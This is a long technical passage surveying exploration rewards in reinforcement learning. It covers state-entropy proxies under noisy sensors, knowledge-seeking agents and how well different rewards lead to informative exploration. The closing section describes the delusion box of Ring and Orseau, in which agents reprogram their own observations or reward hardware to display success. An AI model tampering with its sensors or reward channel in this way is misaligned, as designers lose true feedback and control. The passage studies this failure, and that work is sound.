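A pair is at least as uncertain as either of its members, so $H(S,X)\ge H(X)$. Therefore

$$H(S) \ge H(X) - H(X\mid S)$$

The subtracted term is the sensor's average noise, meaning the entropy of its readings in each state, averaged over the states the agent visits. Suppose that in each state the sensor is equally likely to report any of four cells, and that these four can differ between states. Its noise is then 2 bits. If the observation entropy is 5 bits, the true-state entropy is at least 3 bits, which is the entropy of visiting eight cells equally often.

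Splitting the entropy of the pair the other way turns the bound into an equation:

$$H(S) = H(X) - H(X\mid S) + H(S\mid X)$$

Noise makes observation entropy too high as a measure of state entropy, and ambiguity, the last term, makes it too low. A sensor that reports only which of four nine-cell rooms the robot is in has no noise, so its observation entropy is never higher than the state entropy. But an even split between the rooms gives 2 bits of observation entropy whether the robot uses one cell in each room or all nine.

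The agent usually cannot calculate the average noise, because the average depends on which states it visited. A designer who knows the sensor can instead subtract the noise of the noisiest state, which gives a weaker guarantee that depends only on the observations. This does not help with the camera if the target is position alone, because the 3 bits of variation at a fixed position come from the robot's own choices, which no sensor specification would list as noise.

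### A bound that fails

The same paper gives a second bound, which is meant to limit the gap in both directions using only the observation table $\mathbb{O}$. This table has a row for each state and a column for each observation, and its entries are the observation probabilities. The upper half of the bound is

$$H(S)-H(X)\le \log \sigma_{\max}(\mathbb{O})$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$, the largest singular value, is the greatest factor by which the table can stretch a vector.

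The bound fails in a simple case. Suppose all $N$ states give the same observation and the agent visits them equally often. The true-state entropy is $\log N$ and the observation entropy is zero, so the gap is $\log N$. The table is a column of $N$ ones, whose largest singular value is $\sqrt N$, so the printed bound on the gap is only $\tfrac12\log N$. With 36 cells, the gap is 5.17 bits and the bound is 2.58. The bound also fails for the four-room sensor, where the gap is 3.17 bits and the bound is 1.58.

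The proof omits a factor of two when it introduces the collision entropy, $-\log\sum p^2$, which equals minus twice the logarithm of the vector's length. Restoring the factor removes both counterexamples, but a later step takes a limit in which the agent spends all its time in one state, so the conclusion does not follow for an agent that explores.

A sound bound of the same kind is available. Jensen's inequality, applied to the difference between ambiguity and noise, gives

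$$H(S)-H(X)=\sum_x p(x)\sum_s p(s\mid x)\log\frac{\mathbb{O}(x\mid s)}{p(s\mid x)}\le\log\max_x\sum_s\mathbb{O}(x\mid s)$$

For a noiseless sensor, the sum on the right is the largest number of states that share an observation. That number is 9 for the four-room sensor, so the gap can be at most 3.17 bits, which is the actual gap.

The error matters because the paper uses the faulty bound to justify a modified reward. This reward subtracts a penalty from the observation entropy for readings that many different states could have produced, and so steers the agent towards reliable readings. The supporting corollary states that

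$$H(S)\ge H(X)-H(S\mid X)+\log\sigma_{\max}(\mathbb{O})$$

To prove this, Zamboni and colleagues need a lower bound on $H(S)-H(X)$, but they substitute the upper bound from the earlier theorem. Suppose one of the 36 cells has its own observation and the other 35 share another. If an agent stays in the first cell, its true-state entropy, observation entropy and ambiguity are all zero, yet the corollary guarantees a true-state entropy of at least 2.56 bits. The penalty may still be useful, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

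They tested it in a 44-cell grid of rooms joined by narrow corridors. Each run lasted 55 steps, and one move in ten went in the wrong direction. The sensor reported a cell near the true one, with errors following a discretised bell curve. Over 16 training runs with a fairly accurate sensor, agents rewarded for observation entropy spread their visits almost as well as agents trained on true-state entropy. With a much noisier sensor, the agents rewarded for observation entropy did far worse, with or without the penalty.

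The penalty helped when the agent could reduce the noise. In one version, a corner cell held a pair of "glasses" that made the sensor exact. Plain observation entropy gives an agent no reason to prefer exact readings, since noise also makes observations more varied. The penalised agents collected more reliable readings and came closer to the agents trained on true-state entropy. But when the penalty was too heavy, the agents focused on reducing it and explored less.

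### Sampling states from the belief

A belief is based on the agent's whole record, so the agent can use it to distinguish cells that currently look the same. Zamboni and colleagues therefore propose believed-state entropy as a proxy. After each step, the agent updates its belief and randomly draws one state from it. The reward is the entropy of the states drawn over the run.

The policy also has to act on beliefs without storing a separate rule for each one, because even in small examples the agent could reach between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. Zamboni and colleagues give each hidden state its own action probabilities and average these, weighting each state by its probability in the belief. In a grid of 36 cells with four actions, the policy then needs only 144 numbers. It did at least as well as the alternatives they tested.

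### Earning a reward by staying lost

This proxy gives the agent a reason to remain uncertain. Suppose the robot starts in a random cell in thick fog and stands still for 36 steps, learning nothing about its position. Its belief gives every cell a probability of 1/36. The 36 states drawn from this belief have an average entropy of about 4.36 bits, although the robot never left its cell and its true-state entropy is zero. A robot that always knew its position and covered half of the terrain would earn only 4.17 bits.

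Zamboni and colleagues call this the hallucination problem. It can occur even when the agent's belief follows Bayes' rule exactly, because the agent draws each state separately. The believed path can jump from one corner of the terrain to the opposite one in a single step, which the real robot cannot do.

Two other ways of using the belief would avoid the error if the model is correct. The designer could pool visits over many runs. The believed states would then have the same distribution as the true ones, because the average belief at each step equals the true distribution of positions. The agent could also draw a whole path that fits its record, instead of drawing a separate state for each step. In the fog, every such path would stay in one cell and have an entropy of zero. But pooling doesn't measure how well a single run covers the terrain, drawing whole paths requires more computation,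 and neither method is reliable if the model is wrong.

### What a measured value guarantees

Let $h$ be the true-state entropy of a run, and let $p$ be the probability that the drawn states have a higher entropy than $h$. When they do, their entropy is still at most $\log N$, where $N$ is the number of hidden states. When they do not, it is at most $h$. The average believed-state entropy $\tilde J$ therefore satisfies

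$$\tilde J\le p\log N+(1-p)\,h$$

and rearranging gives a lower bound on the true value:

$$h\ge\frac{\tilde J-p\log N}{1-p}$$

With 36 cells, the maximum entropy is $\log_2 36$, or about 5.17 bits. Suppose the measured believed-state entropy is 3.5 bits. If the overestimation probability is 0.02, the bound is $(3.5-0.02\times5.17)/0.98$, or about 3.47 bits, which is close to the measured value. At a probability of 0.5, the bound falls to 1.83 bits, and above about 0.68 it is negative and therefore uninformative.

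Zamboni and colleagues define the overestimation probability to include ties. Under this definition, an agent that always knew its state would have $p=1$, and the formula would divide by zero even though the proxy was exactly right. Counting only strict overestimates fixes this without affecting the argument. Zamboni and colleagues also derive an upper bound, $\tilde J/p$, but at $p=0.5$ it is 7 bits, more than any path through 36 cells can have.

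Measuring $p$ requires knowing the true path. A designer can do this in a simulator, but an agent that never sees the state cannot, so it cannot tell whether 3.5 bits of observation entropy guarantee 3.47 bits of state entropy or guarantee nothing.

### A penalty for uncertainty

The remedy is to charge the agent for the entropy of its beliefs. If $b_t$ is the belief at step $t$, the new score for a run is the entropy of the drawn states minus

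$$\rho\sum_t H(b_t)$$

where $\rho$ sets the size of the penalty. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The agent completes a batch of runs with its current policy, updating its belief after every observation.
2. It draws one state from each belief and computes the entropy of the states drawn in each run.
3. It adds up the entropies of the beliefs in that run, multiplies the sum by $\rho$ and subtracts the result.
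4. It changes its policy to make the actions from high-scoring runs more likely.

Zamboni and colleagues used batches of ten runs and found that a $\rho$ of about 0.02 worked best. In the fog, the robot's belief has an entropy of 5.17 bits at each of the 36 steps, so its penalty is $0.02\times36\times5.17\approx3.72$ bits, and its score falls from 4.36 to 0.64 bits. The robot that covered half of the terrain while always knowing its position has no penalty and keeps its score of 4.17 bits, so the agent now scores higher by leaving the fog.

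The penalised score can still exceed the true-state entropy, so it is not a reliable lower bound. The paper points out that the score is never more than the believed-state entropy, but that may itself be far above the true-state entropy. The robot in the fog still scores 0.64 bits, although its true-state entropy is zero. A larger $\rho$ would remove this excess, but it would also discourage the robot from entering places where its sensors work badly, and the wounded person might be in one of them.

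### Tests in small grids

Zamboni and colleagues compared the proxies in four small environments:

| Environment | What the sensor reports |
|---|---|
| 25 cells, one room | A cell near the true one |
| 36 cells, four rooms | A cell near the true one |
| 36 cells, four rooms | The number of the room |
| 36 cells, four rooms | The left or right half of the grid |

The agent could move in four directions unless a wall blocked it. In some versions every move succeeded, and in others one move in ten went in a different direction. Each run had as many steps as there were cells, so an agent could get the maximum score only by visiting every cell exactly once. The researchers trained separate agents on observation entropy, believed-state entropy, the penalised version and true-state entropy. They repeated each experiment 16 times and scored every agent on true-state entropy.

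When moves always succeeded and the sensor was only slightly noisy, all four rewards worked equally well. As the observations became less informative, observation entropy did worse, while the two belief-based rewards still worked well. For example, if the sensor reports only which half of the grid the robot is in, a robot that steps back and forth across the middle earns the maximum observation entropy of 1 bit while visiting just two cells.

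Unreliable moves were also a problem for plain believed-state entropy. An agent whose moves sometimes fail becomes less sure of its position as it travels, and agents trained without a penalty had highly uncertain beliefs by the end. With the penalty, belief entropy fell during training while true-state entropy rose. In every setting, the penalty led to faster learning or a better final result.

Training on true-state entropy usually gave the best results, but the penalised reward did slightly better in one setting where the observations were very weakly related to the hidden state. This may be because the penalty trains the agent to find out where it is, which it needs to know to carry out any plan for covering the grid.

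These agents had exact beliefs. To simulate approximate beliefs, Zamboni and colleagues added random noise to every probability in the belief, with a variance of up to 0.04. Small errors made little difference, and the penalised agents were much more robust to larger ones.

The test used random noise, which pushes the belief in no particular direction, so it supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that the results cover any approximate belief with bounded error. A learned world model may make the same mistake every time, such as placing the robot on the wrong side of a certain door, and the agent could then be certain but wrong. The penalty would not discourage this, because it measures only how uncertain the belief is. The method also needs a list of the possible hidden states, which a designer may not have for a collapsed building or a stream of camera images.

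Belief-based training took roughly 25% to 45% longer than training on observation entropy, and every experiment finished within an hour on ordinary processors. The paper left learned beliefs and continuous environments to future work.

### Work since 2024

Much of the later work on state entropy addresses other questions. Zamboni, Mutti and Restelli (2025), in *Towards Principled Multi-Agent Task Agnostic Exploration*, return to the example of rescue robots, with several in a collapsed building, but assume that the robots can see the state. The problem is then whose visits to count. If two robots each cover a different half of 36 cells, each robot's visits have an entropy of 4.17 bits, while their pooled visits have 5.17 bits. Rewarding the pooled entropy therefore lets the robots divide the building between them, whereas rewarding each robot's own entropy pushes both to cover all of it.

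*Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026) offers a faster way to calculate a policy that spreads visits evenly. The method currently handles only deterministic environments and, according to the paper, is poorly suited to noisy-TV problems.

Designers still use observation entropy when the state is hidden. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) describes a version for teams that bases each agent's reward on how far its latest observation is from similar ones earlier in the episode. Rewarding the variety of the whole team's observations is harder because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with team size, making these distance-based estimates less accurate.

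Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, apply a related idea to agents that act through text. They treat each distinct observation as a state and penalise the agent whenever one repeats within an episode. If the sensor has no noise, so that each hidden state always produces the same text, the states must vary at least as much as the text. Dupty and colleagues add that noisy or free-form text would need a more sophisticated comparison, because one state could then have many descriptions.

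The occupancy agent of Mylonas and Moreno-Bote doesn't need to count visits, because its reward depends only on its own actions, but that reward does not require it to cover the hidden states evenly. Other researchers have begun to directly measure the mismatch between coverage of observations and coverage of hidden states. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) reports separately how many observations an agent has covered and how many positions it has visited.

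Maximising state entropy can be the wrong goal even when the agent can count its visits perfectly. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) construct an environment of three visible states in which every policy that maximises state entropy leads the agent to a random state, where it stays and learns nothing.

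## Does an agent that maximises the reward perfectly explore well?

In the three-state environment built by Viteri and colleagues, the agent follows the best possible policy for its reward and still learns nothing, so more training or a better estimator would not help. Theorists find such faults in a reward by assuming that the agent updates its belief exactly and plans without error, then working out what its best policy does.

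### An agent that seeks only knowledge

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an agent whose only goal is to gather as much information as possible about which world it is in. A world is a set of rules that gives the probability of every observation after every sequence of actions, and it can contain hidden states of any kind. The agent starts with a list of possible worlds, which may be infinitely long, and gives each one a positive probability. The paper concentrates on the list of all random environments that a computer program could simulate, where the agent gives higher probability to simpler ones.

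Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, restate the value that this agent maximises. Let $b_t(\theta)$ be its present credence in world $\theta$. Let $P^\pi_\theta$ be the distribution of the observations that policy $\pi$ would produce in that world up to a fixed final step, and let $\bar P^\pi$ be the agent's own forecast, which averages $P^\pi_\theta$ over its belief. Then

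$$V_t(\pi)=\sum_\theta b_t(\theta)\,D\big(P^\pi_\theta\,\|\,\bar P^\pi\big)$$

This is the expected information gain about the world from following $\pi$ to the end.

Orseau and colleagues prove that the agent does not treat noise as information and that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, where it could no longer learn from the rest of the environment. However, it can avoid a trap only if its belief indicates some risk of one.

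### Why it learns about actions it never takes

Their main theorem is that the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. Leike and Hutter point out that a Bayesian agent does not generally do this. With a suitable prior, it learns the value of its own policy, but if it never listens at the two doors, it may never learn what it would have heard.

The definition of the value shows why the knowledge-seeker does better. Let $\theta^*$ be the true world. No term in the sum is negative, so for every policy $\pi$

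$$b_t(\theta^*)\,D\big(P^\pi_{\theta^*}\,\|\,\bar P^\pi\big)\;\le\;V_t(\pi)\;\le\;\max_{\pi'}V_t(\pi')$$

The value of the most informative policy therefore limits the error in the agent's forecasts for every policy, including those it never follows. Suppose the agent assigns the true world a credence of 0.2, and the most informative policy would gain the agent 0.01 bits of information. Its forecast for any policy is then within 0.05 bits of the truth.

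If the true world is on the list, then with probability one Bayes' rule prevents the credence in it from converging to zero. The value of the best policy converges to zero if the initial belief has finite entropy $H(b_0)$, because the total information gain can't exceed that entropy. If the agent discounts later gains by a constant factor $\gamma$, the expected values of its policy at successive steps add up to at most $H(b_0)/(1-\gamma)$. With 1 bit of initial uncertainty and $\gamma=0.9$, the sum is at most 10 bits, so the expected number of steps at which the policy is worth over 0.1 bits is at most 100. For any fixed number of steps, discounting changes the limit on forecasts only by a constant factor.

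The theorem thus assumes that the true world is on the list. Viteri and colleagues add that the theorem also places conditions on the prior and the planning horizon, and requires that a policy with the highest information gain exists.

### Knowledge and surprise

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compares this agent with two others that seek improbable observations. The Shannon agent's reward is the surprisal of its observation, and the Square agent's is minus the probability it had assigned to the observation. Expected surprisal is information gain plus noise, so seeking surprise is the same as seeking knowledge if every possible environment is deterministic, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) confirms.

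Leike and Hutter found an exception for worlds that can end. In their example, one action has a 0.1 probability of returning an observation, which is 0 in the first world and 1 in the second. Another action has a 0.5 probability of returning 0 in both worlds. If an action returns no observation, the interaction stops. Using these probabilities directly in the entropy formula gives 0.432 for the first action and 0.5 for the second, so the agent prefers the action from which it learns nothing. Rescaling the probabilities of the possible observations so that they add up to one fixes this.

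In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) ran all three agents in small mazes. When there was a source of noise, the Shannon and Square agents stayed with it and did not explore, while the knowledge-seeker explored normally. In a 10-by-10 maze where a dispenser gave rewards at random, a knowledge-seeker that knew neither the layout nor the dispenser's location visited every reachable tile. It still had something to learn at step 200, long after it had seen them all, because one visit without a reward does not prove that a tile has no dispenser.

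Aslanides and colleagues stress that these agents are models of ideal behaviour, not practical algorithms. Leike and Hutter show that a program can approximate a nearly optimal knowledge-seeking policy by producing answers that eventually stop changing, but nobody can tell from the output when the last change has happened.

An agent that seeks an external reward can also use a knowledge-seeking policy to explore. Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, a design by Lattimore that does this. When the best knowledge-seeking policy would gain more information than a threshold, which shrinks over time, the agent follows that policy for a while. Otherwise it maximises external reward. Averaged over time, the value of the agent's behaviour approaches the best value available from its situation at each moment.

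### Using one record to simulate another

The 2013 theorem, too, covers only the actions an agent can still take "from wherever it then is". An agent can waste its only chance to learn something, so that none of its remaining actions would reveal it. The theorem still holds, because the agent predicts the results of those actions well.

Viteri and colleagues instead compare policies from the start. Under their criterion, one policy explores at least as well as another if its record could be used to simulate the other's. The simulator may make random choices and knows both policies and all the possible worlds, but not which world is true.

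In the two-door problem, randomly reversing two in seven readings from an ear that is right 85% of the time simulates an ear that is right 65% of the time. An agent that never listens cannot simulate the better ear. Its best substitute is a fair coin, which gives "left" a probability of 0.5 when the true probability is 0.85 or 0.15, an error of 0.35 in either case.

To define the error in general, let $K_{\pi,t}(\theta)$ be the distribution of the records that policy $\pi$ produces in $t$ steps in world $\theta$, and let $G$ be a rule for turning one record into another, possibly at random. The error in simulating $n$ steps of policy $\rho$ is

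$$\delta(K_{\pi,t},K_{\rho,n})=\min_G\,\max_\theta\,\tfrac12\sum_z\big|(GK_{\pi,t})(\theta,z)-K_{\rho,n}(\theta,z)\big|$$

where $z$ runs over the possible records. (Strictly, the minimum and maximum may be limits.) Policy $\pi$ explores at least as well as $\rho$ if, for every $n$, this error falls to zero as $t$ grows. If the reverse is false, $\pi$ explores strictly better and $\rho$ is "dominated".

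An error of $\delta$ means that, in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, using the simulated record instead of the real one lowers the best expected payoff by at most $\delta$. But the criterion does not account for how quickly an agent gathers information. An agent with the 65% ear can listen until it is nearly certain where the tiger is and then simulate any number of readings from the 85% ear, so policies that keep listening with either ear count as equally good.

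### The alarm

Viteri and colleagues apply the criterion to a machine whose alarm either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the agent starts the machine, it permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, the first observation reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays blank. In play mode, the first observation is random, and the display stays on, showing a digit that the agent selects by pressing a button, in one of two colours chosen at random. The display updates at every other step. In both modes, the agent can tell at the steps in between whether the alarm is ringing.

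The record of an agent that inspected is enough to simulate any record from play mode, because the rule behind the display is known. The simulation selects the digits, tosses coins for the colours and copies the alarm signals. A record from play mode is not enough to simulate the record of an agent that inspected. After any finite silence, the alarm may still ring later or may never ring, and an agent in play mode has the same record in both cases. Any simulated answer to the startup question is therefore wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. If the agent inspects with probability $s$, its simulation error is $(1-s)/2$ however long it observes.

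Inspection is thus the best choice. Several common rewards nevertheless lead the agent to skip it.

**Count bonuses** reward observations the agent has rarely seen. In the version Viteri and colleagues study, an observation that has already occurred $N$ times earns $1/\sqrt{N+1}$. After inspecting, the agent sees almost nothing but blanks and silence, which share a label, so it can earn at most 20.6 over 100 steps. An agent that chooses play mode and keeps the display busy earns at least 25.2. In runs of 64 steps or more, the best policies all skip inspection. Over an endless run, every policy earns an infinite total and an average of zero per step, so neither the total nor the average can be used to rank policies.

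**Surprisal** also favours play. For its rewards, Viteri and colleagues assume that the agent gives a probability of 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to its ringing at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second, and so on. The expected surprisal and information gain at the first five steps are then, in bits:

| Observation | Surprisal, inspect | Surprisal, play | Information, inspect | Information, play |
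|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First display | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First alarm signal | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Second display | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second alarm signal | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

The startup answer comes with a random colour, so it has the same surprisal as the random observation in play mode. From then on, the agent earns one bit in play mode for every random colour. It also earns more from the alarm signals, because it did not ask about them in advance. Every optimal policy skips inspection at any discount factor, so making the agent more patient does not help. The Square reward has the same optimal policies.

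**Empowerment** measures how much the agent's actions can influence a later observation. It is the mutual information between a sequence of actions and the final observation, maximised over all probability distributions from which the sequence could be drawn. An active display gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment, because the agent controls the digit. A blank display gives it none, and the agent cannot influence the alarm in either mode. An agent rewarded for empowerment therefore always chooses play, which keeps it in control of a display whose behaviour it already understood.

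### How much the standard matters

These results depend partly on judging each policy by its worst possible world. After observing ten silent alarm signals, an agent in play mode puts the chance of a later alarm at 1 in 1,025. On average over its prior, the agent soon knows what it would have learned by inspecting, and has lost only time. The worst case stays bad because the agent can never rule out every later alarm.

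Suppose the machine were changed slightly so that the alarm gave no signal after startup. Skipping inspection would then leave the agent ignorant for ever, making the loss permanent under either standard, and all three rewards would still favour play.

Viteri and colleagues also give examples with only two possible worlds, where the average and the worst case can't differ in this way. In one, the agent can either read an unknown bit or move at random to one of two other places, and then stays where it is. An agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle, with equal weights on the entropy of its actions and of their outcomes, reads the bit only a third of the time, because that makes the three outcomes equally likely. If its reward counted only the entropy of its actions, as in the simulations by Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, it would read the bit half the time.

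Another example is the method "Diversity Is All You Need", which rewards an agent for learning skills that an observer can tell apart by the states they lead to. With two skills, only one can include reading the bit, because otherwise both would sometimes lead to the same state. An agent that picks a skill at random therefore reads the bit at most half the time.

Compression progress, a form of learning progress that Schmidhuber proposed, can also fail. It rewards an agent when an update to its compressor shortens the description of everything the agent has seen. Viteri and colleagues imagine two buttons. One reveals an unknown bit and the other shows a coin toss, and the first answer then repeats for ever. Averaged over the unknown bit, the two buttons produce equally varied records, so a compressor without information about which button is which can't reward the informative one for being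 informative. For any compressor fixed in advance, the buttons can be wired so that an optimal policy presses the coin button. Information gain avoids this only because the designer has specified the bit, not the coin, as the unknown.

### Four bits at once or three in stages

Rewards for changes in belief all favour inspection on the alarm when the agent discounts the future. But they differ in how they measure a change, and the choice can alter what the agent learns. Let $q$ be the belief before an observation and $p$ the belief after it. Besides information gain, Viteri and colleagues study three measures:

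$$\text{Brier}=\sum_\theta(p_\theta-q_\theta)^2,\qquad \text{Hellinger}=\sum_\theta(\sqrt{p_\theta}-\sqrt{q_\theta})^2,\qquad \text{absolute}=\sum_\theta|p_\theta-q_\theta|$$

The Hellinger and absolute rewards come from the 2013 paper by Orseau and colleagues.

Suppose there are 16 equally likely worlds, one for each string of four bits. The agent's first action settles what it will see. One option reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals the first three, one at a time, and never reveals the fourth. Without discounting, the total rewards are:

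| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 |

An agent can earn more absolute reward by learning less, if the information arrives in separate updates. The first bit rules out eight of the 16 worlds, which lose a probability of 1/16 each, and the other eight gain 1/16 each, so the changes add up to 1. Each later bit also halves the list and earns 1, so three bits that arrive one at a time earn 3, and four earn 4. When all four bits arrive together, the true world gains 15/16 and the others lose 15/16 between them, for a total of about 1.88. A single update can never earn more than 2, however much it reveals, but the total from separate updates has no such limit.

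Information gain avoids the problem because its expected total depends only on the initial and final beliefs. The same is true of the Brier reward, whose expected total equals the expected rise in $\sum_\theta p_\theta^2$. This sum starts at 1/16 and ends at 1 if the agent learns four bits, or 1/2 if it learns three, whatever the number of stages.

Even under the faulty rewards, an agent will take the four bits immediately if its discount factor is below about 0.56 for the absolute reward or 0.85 for the Hellinger reward. An agent with a higher discount factor is more patient but ends up knowing less.

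The example is consistent with the 2013 theorem. Once the agent has chosen the staged option, none of its remaining actions can reveal the fourth bit, so it can predict all their results perfectly.

### Sooner or later

On the alarm, information gain has a different weakness. Its undiscounted total is 2 bits for every policy, so an agent that maximises it has no reason to inspect. The agent's initial belief has an entropy of 2 bits. If it inspects, it expects to gain 1 bit at startup and another bit from the alarm signals. If it plays, it gains nothing at startup but expects to gain all 2 bits from the alarm signals, since a long silence makes it ever more certain that the alarm will never ring. The Brier reward has the same flaw, with a total of 2/3 for every policy.

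Discounting breaks the tie because inspection brings the information sooner. With a discount factor of 0.9, inspecting is worth 1.68 bits and playing 1.27. At 0.99, the values are 1.96 and 1.91. The advantage shrinks as the discount factor approaches 1 and disappears only when it equals 1. The Hellinger and absolute rewards, which fail in the four-bit example, favour inspection here even without discounting.

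However, discounting does not always solve this problem. For example, one mode might reveal a bit immediately, while another reveals both that bit and a second one, but only after ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two later bits are worth only $2\times0.9^{10}\approx0.70$, compared with 1 for the immediate bit, so the agent chooses the faster mode. This policy is dominated, because the record of the slower mode could be used to simulate that of the faster one, but not the other way round.

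### When the list of worlds is finite

Viteri and colleagues prove that, without discounting, a policy that explores strictly better always has a strictly higher total information gain, provided that there are finitely many possible worlds and the prior excludes none of them. So no policy explores strictly better than one with the highest total. If some policy explores at least as well as every other, the policies with the highest total are exactly those that do so.

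The theorem also covers the Brier reward and any other reward equal to the expected rise in a continuous, strictly convex function of the belief. Strict convexity, which means that the function has no straight stretches, is necessary. The probability of the most likely world, which is the agent's chance of guessing correctly, is convex but not strictly convex. In the two-door problem, this chance is 0.85 after one reading. A second reading either raises it to 0.97 or lowers it to 0.5, and the average is still 0.85. An agent that stops after two readings has explored strictly better than one that stops after one, but both receive the same expected reward if the reward is the rise in this chance.

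The proof uses the average error to bound the worst-case error. If the least probable world has prior probability $a$ and a simulation has average error $\varepsilon$, its error in any single world is at most $\varepsilon/a$. With 16 equally likely worlds, an average error of 0.001 means an error of at most 0.016 in each.

With infinitely many worlds, there may be no smallest probability, so giving every world a positive probability does not guarantee that the worst error vanishes when the average error does. In the alarm example, the probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on fall towards zero, so the average error can vanish while the worst error stays at one half.

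The guarantee extends to some infinite lists of worlds. Besides finite prior entropy, the main extra condition is roughly that if the behaviour of a sequence of worlds on the list converges, the world it converges to must also be on the list. The alarm example breaks this condition. In worlds with later and later alarms, the machine always gives the startup answer "it will ring". These worlds approach one where the machine gives that answer but never rings, which is not on the list.

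### A perfect score and its limits

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that works for any list of worlds. They choose a sequence of short experiments $T_1,T_2,\dots$ that between them approximate everything an agent could do in a finite time. Let $\ell_j(\pi)$ be the error that remains, however long the agent observes, when its record is used to simulate $T_j$. With positive weights $w_j$ that add up to one, the score is

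$$J_w(\pi)=1-\sum_j w_j\,\ell_j(\pi)$$

A policy that explores strictly better always has a higher score, and a policy that can simulate every other has a score of 1.

Sometimes no single policy has the lowest error in every simulation. Suppose there are two unknown bits, and the agent's first action reveals one of them and makes the other permanently unavailable. If the agent reads the first bit with probability $s$ and the second otherwise, its error in simulating a reading is $(1-s)/2$ for the first bit and $s/2$ for the second. Lowering one error raises the other, so no policy dominates another with a different $s$. Which compromise the agent prefers then depends on the designer's weights.

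No algorithm can calculate such a score for every policy, either. In the proof, the agent can wait or reveal an unknown bit. Its policy is to wait while it runs an arbitrary computer program, and to reveal the bit only if the program halts. If the program halts, the agent eventually learns as much as if it had revealed the bit immediately, and the policy has the same score. If the program never halts, the policy has the lower score of one that always waits. An algorithm that could approximate every score to any desired accuracy could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible. Finding a good policy can still be easy. In this example, the agent only needs to reveal the bit immediately.

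### Planning in small worlds

To test how much these differences matter over a few steps, Viteri and colleagues calculated policies for 22 small classes of environments, each with four or eight possible worlds. In seven classes, the agent had to learn two bits from noisy readings, sometimes with delays or irreversible choices. They generated the other 15 at random. With two actions and two observations, there are 128 possible three-step plans. One new objective minimises the average error in simulating these plans, and another minimises the largest error. The comparison also included information gain, the Brier reward, a count bonus and random actions.

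Each policy collected three observations, and the researchers measured its error on the hardest of the 32,768 four-step plans. The average-error objective beat the Brier reward in 18 classes, tied in two and lost in two. The largest-error objective beat it in 19, tied in one and lost in two. Some advantage was to be expected, because both objectives minimise the same kind of error that the test measures, but for shorter plans.

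The average-error policy did worse against a policy chosen to minimise the largest error while earning at least as much Brier reward. The new policy won in 15 classes, tied in one and lost in six. In 21 of these 22 pairs, neither policy's record could exactly simulate the other's. Each record contained information that the other lacked, so which policy looks better depends on how the designer combines the errors.

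A further test gave the agents more steps. For each class, the researchers fixed the three-step policies chosen by all six methods and checked whether an agent's record could simulate every one of them with an error of at most 0.02. The numbers of classes in which it could were:

| Objective | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Brier | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Count bonus | 1 | 3 | 5 |
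| Random actions | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Average simulation error | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Largest simulation error | 1 | 4 | 16 |

Both simulation objectives do worse than the Brier reward at four steps and better at five. With a stricter limit of 0.01 at five steps, the average-error objective and the Brier reward tie at nine classes each.

An agent given more steps could not always reproduce what it could have learned in fewer. In one class with delayed readings, the best four-step policy for the Brier reward could not simulate the best three-step policy for that reward, and had an error of 0.072. Requiring an error of at most 0.02 would have lowered the reward by only 0.47% of its maximum. Policies with nearly equal rewards can therefore collect noticeably different evidence.

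Viteri and colleagues designed these comparisons after looking at the cases, and they do not claim that their objectives are better in general. In an earlier benchmark, for which they set the criteria in advance, they scored agents on how well they could answer yes-or-no questions about which world was true. Their simulation objective tied with the Brier reward in five of the ten classes and lost to it in the other five.

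## Can the agent earn the reward while deceiving itself or causing harm?

The comparisons so far assume that the agent does not alter its observations, but an agent that can tamper with its own sensors has another way to raise its reward. Ring and Orseau studied this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) using an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the environment and the agent. With each action, the agent also sends the box a program $d$, which the box applies to the true observation $o^e$ to produce the observation the agent receives, $o=d(o^e)$. At first the program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with one that always shows success. The box represents any real-world shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that hands out the reward.

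### Four agents and a delusion box

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan perfectly and differ only in what they want.

The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it programs the box to show a reward of 1 forever. The agent may be unsure whether the box works. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will use the box once it thinks the chance that the box works is above two thirds, and possibly sooner.

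The goal-seeking agent wants to observe a particular result as early as possible, and each step of delay halves the result's value. If achieving the real goal takes ten steps and the box can display the same result in three, a 1 in 128 chance that the box works is enough to make using it as valuable to the agent as pursuing the real goal.

The prediction-seeking agent earns a reward of 1 for each observation it predicts correctly, so it sets the box to produce a predictable sequence and never observes the true environment again.

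*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) introduces the knowledge-seeking agent. It seeks a record of observations that it would have considered improbable beforehand, because in a deterministic world such a record rules out many possible worlds. The agent can predict whatever it has programmed the box to show, so those observations rule out nothing. It may try the box to learn how the box works, but it has no lasting use for it.

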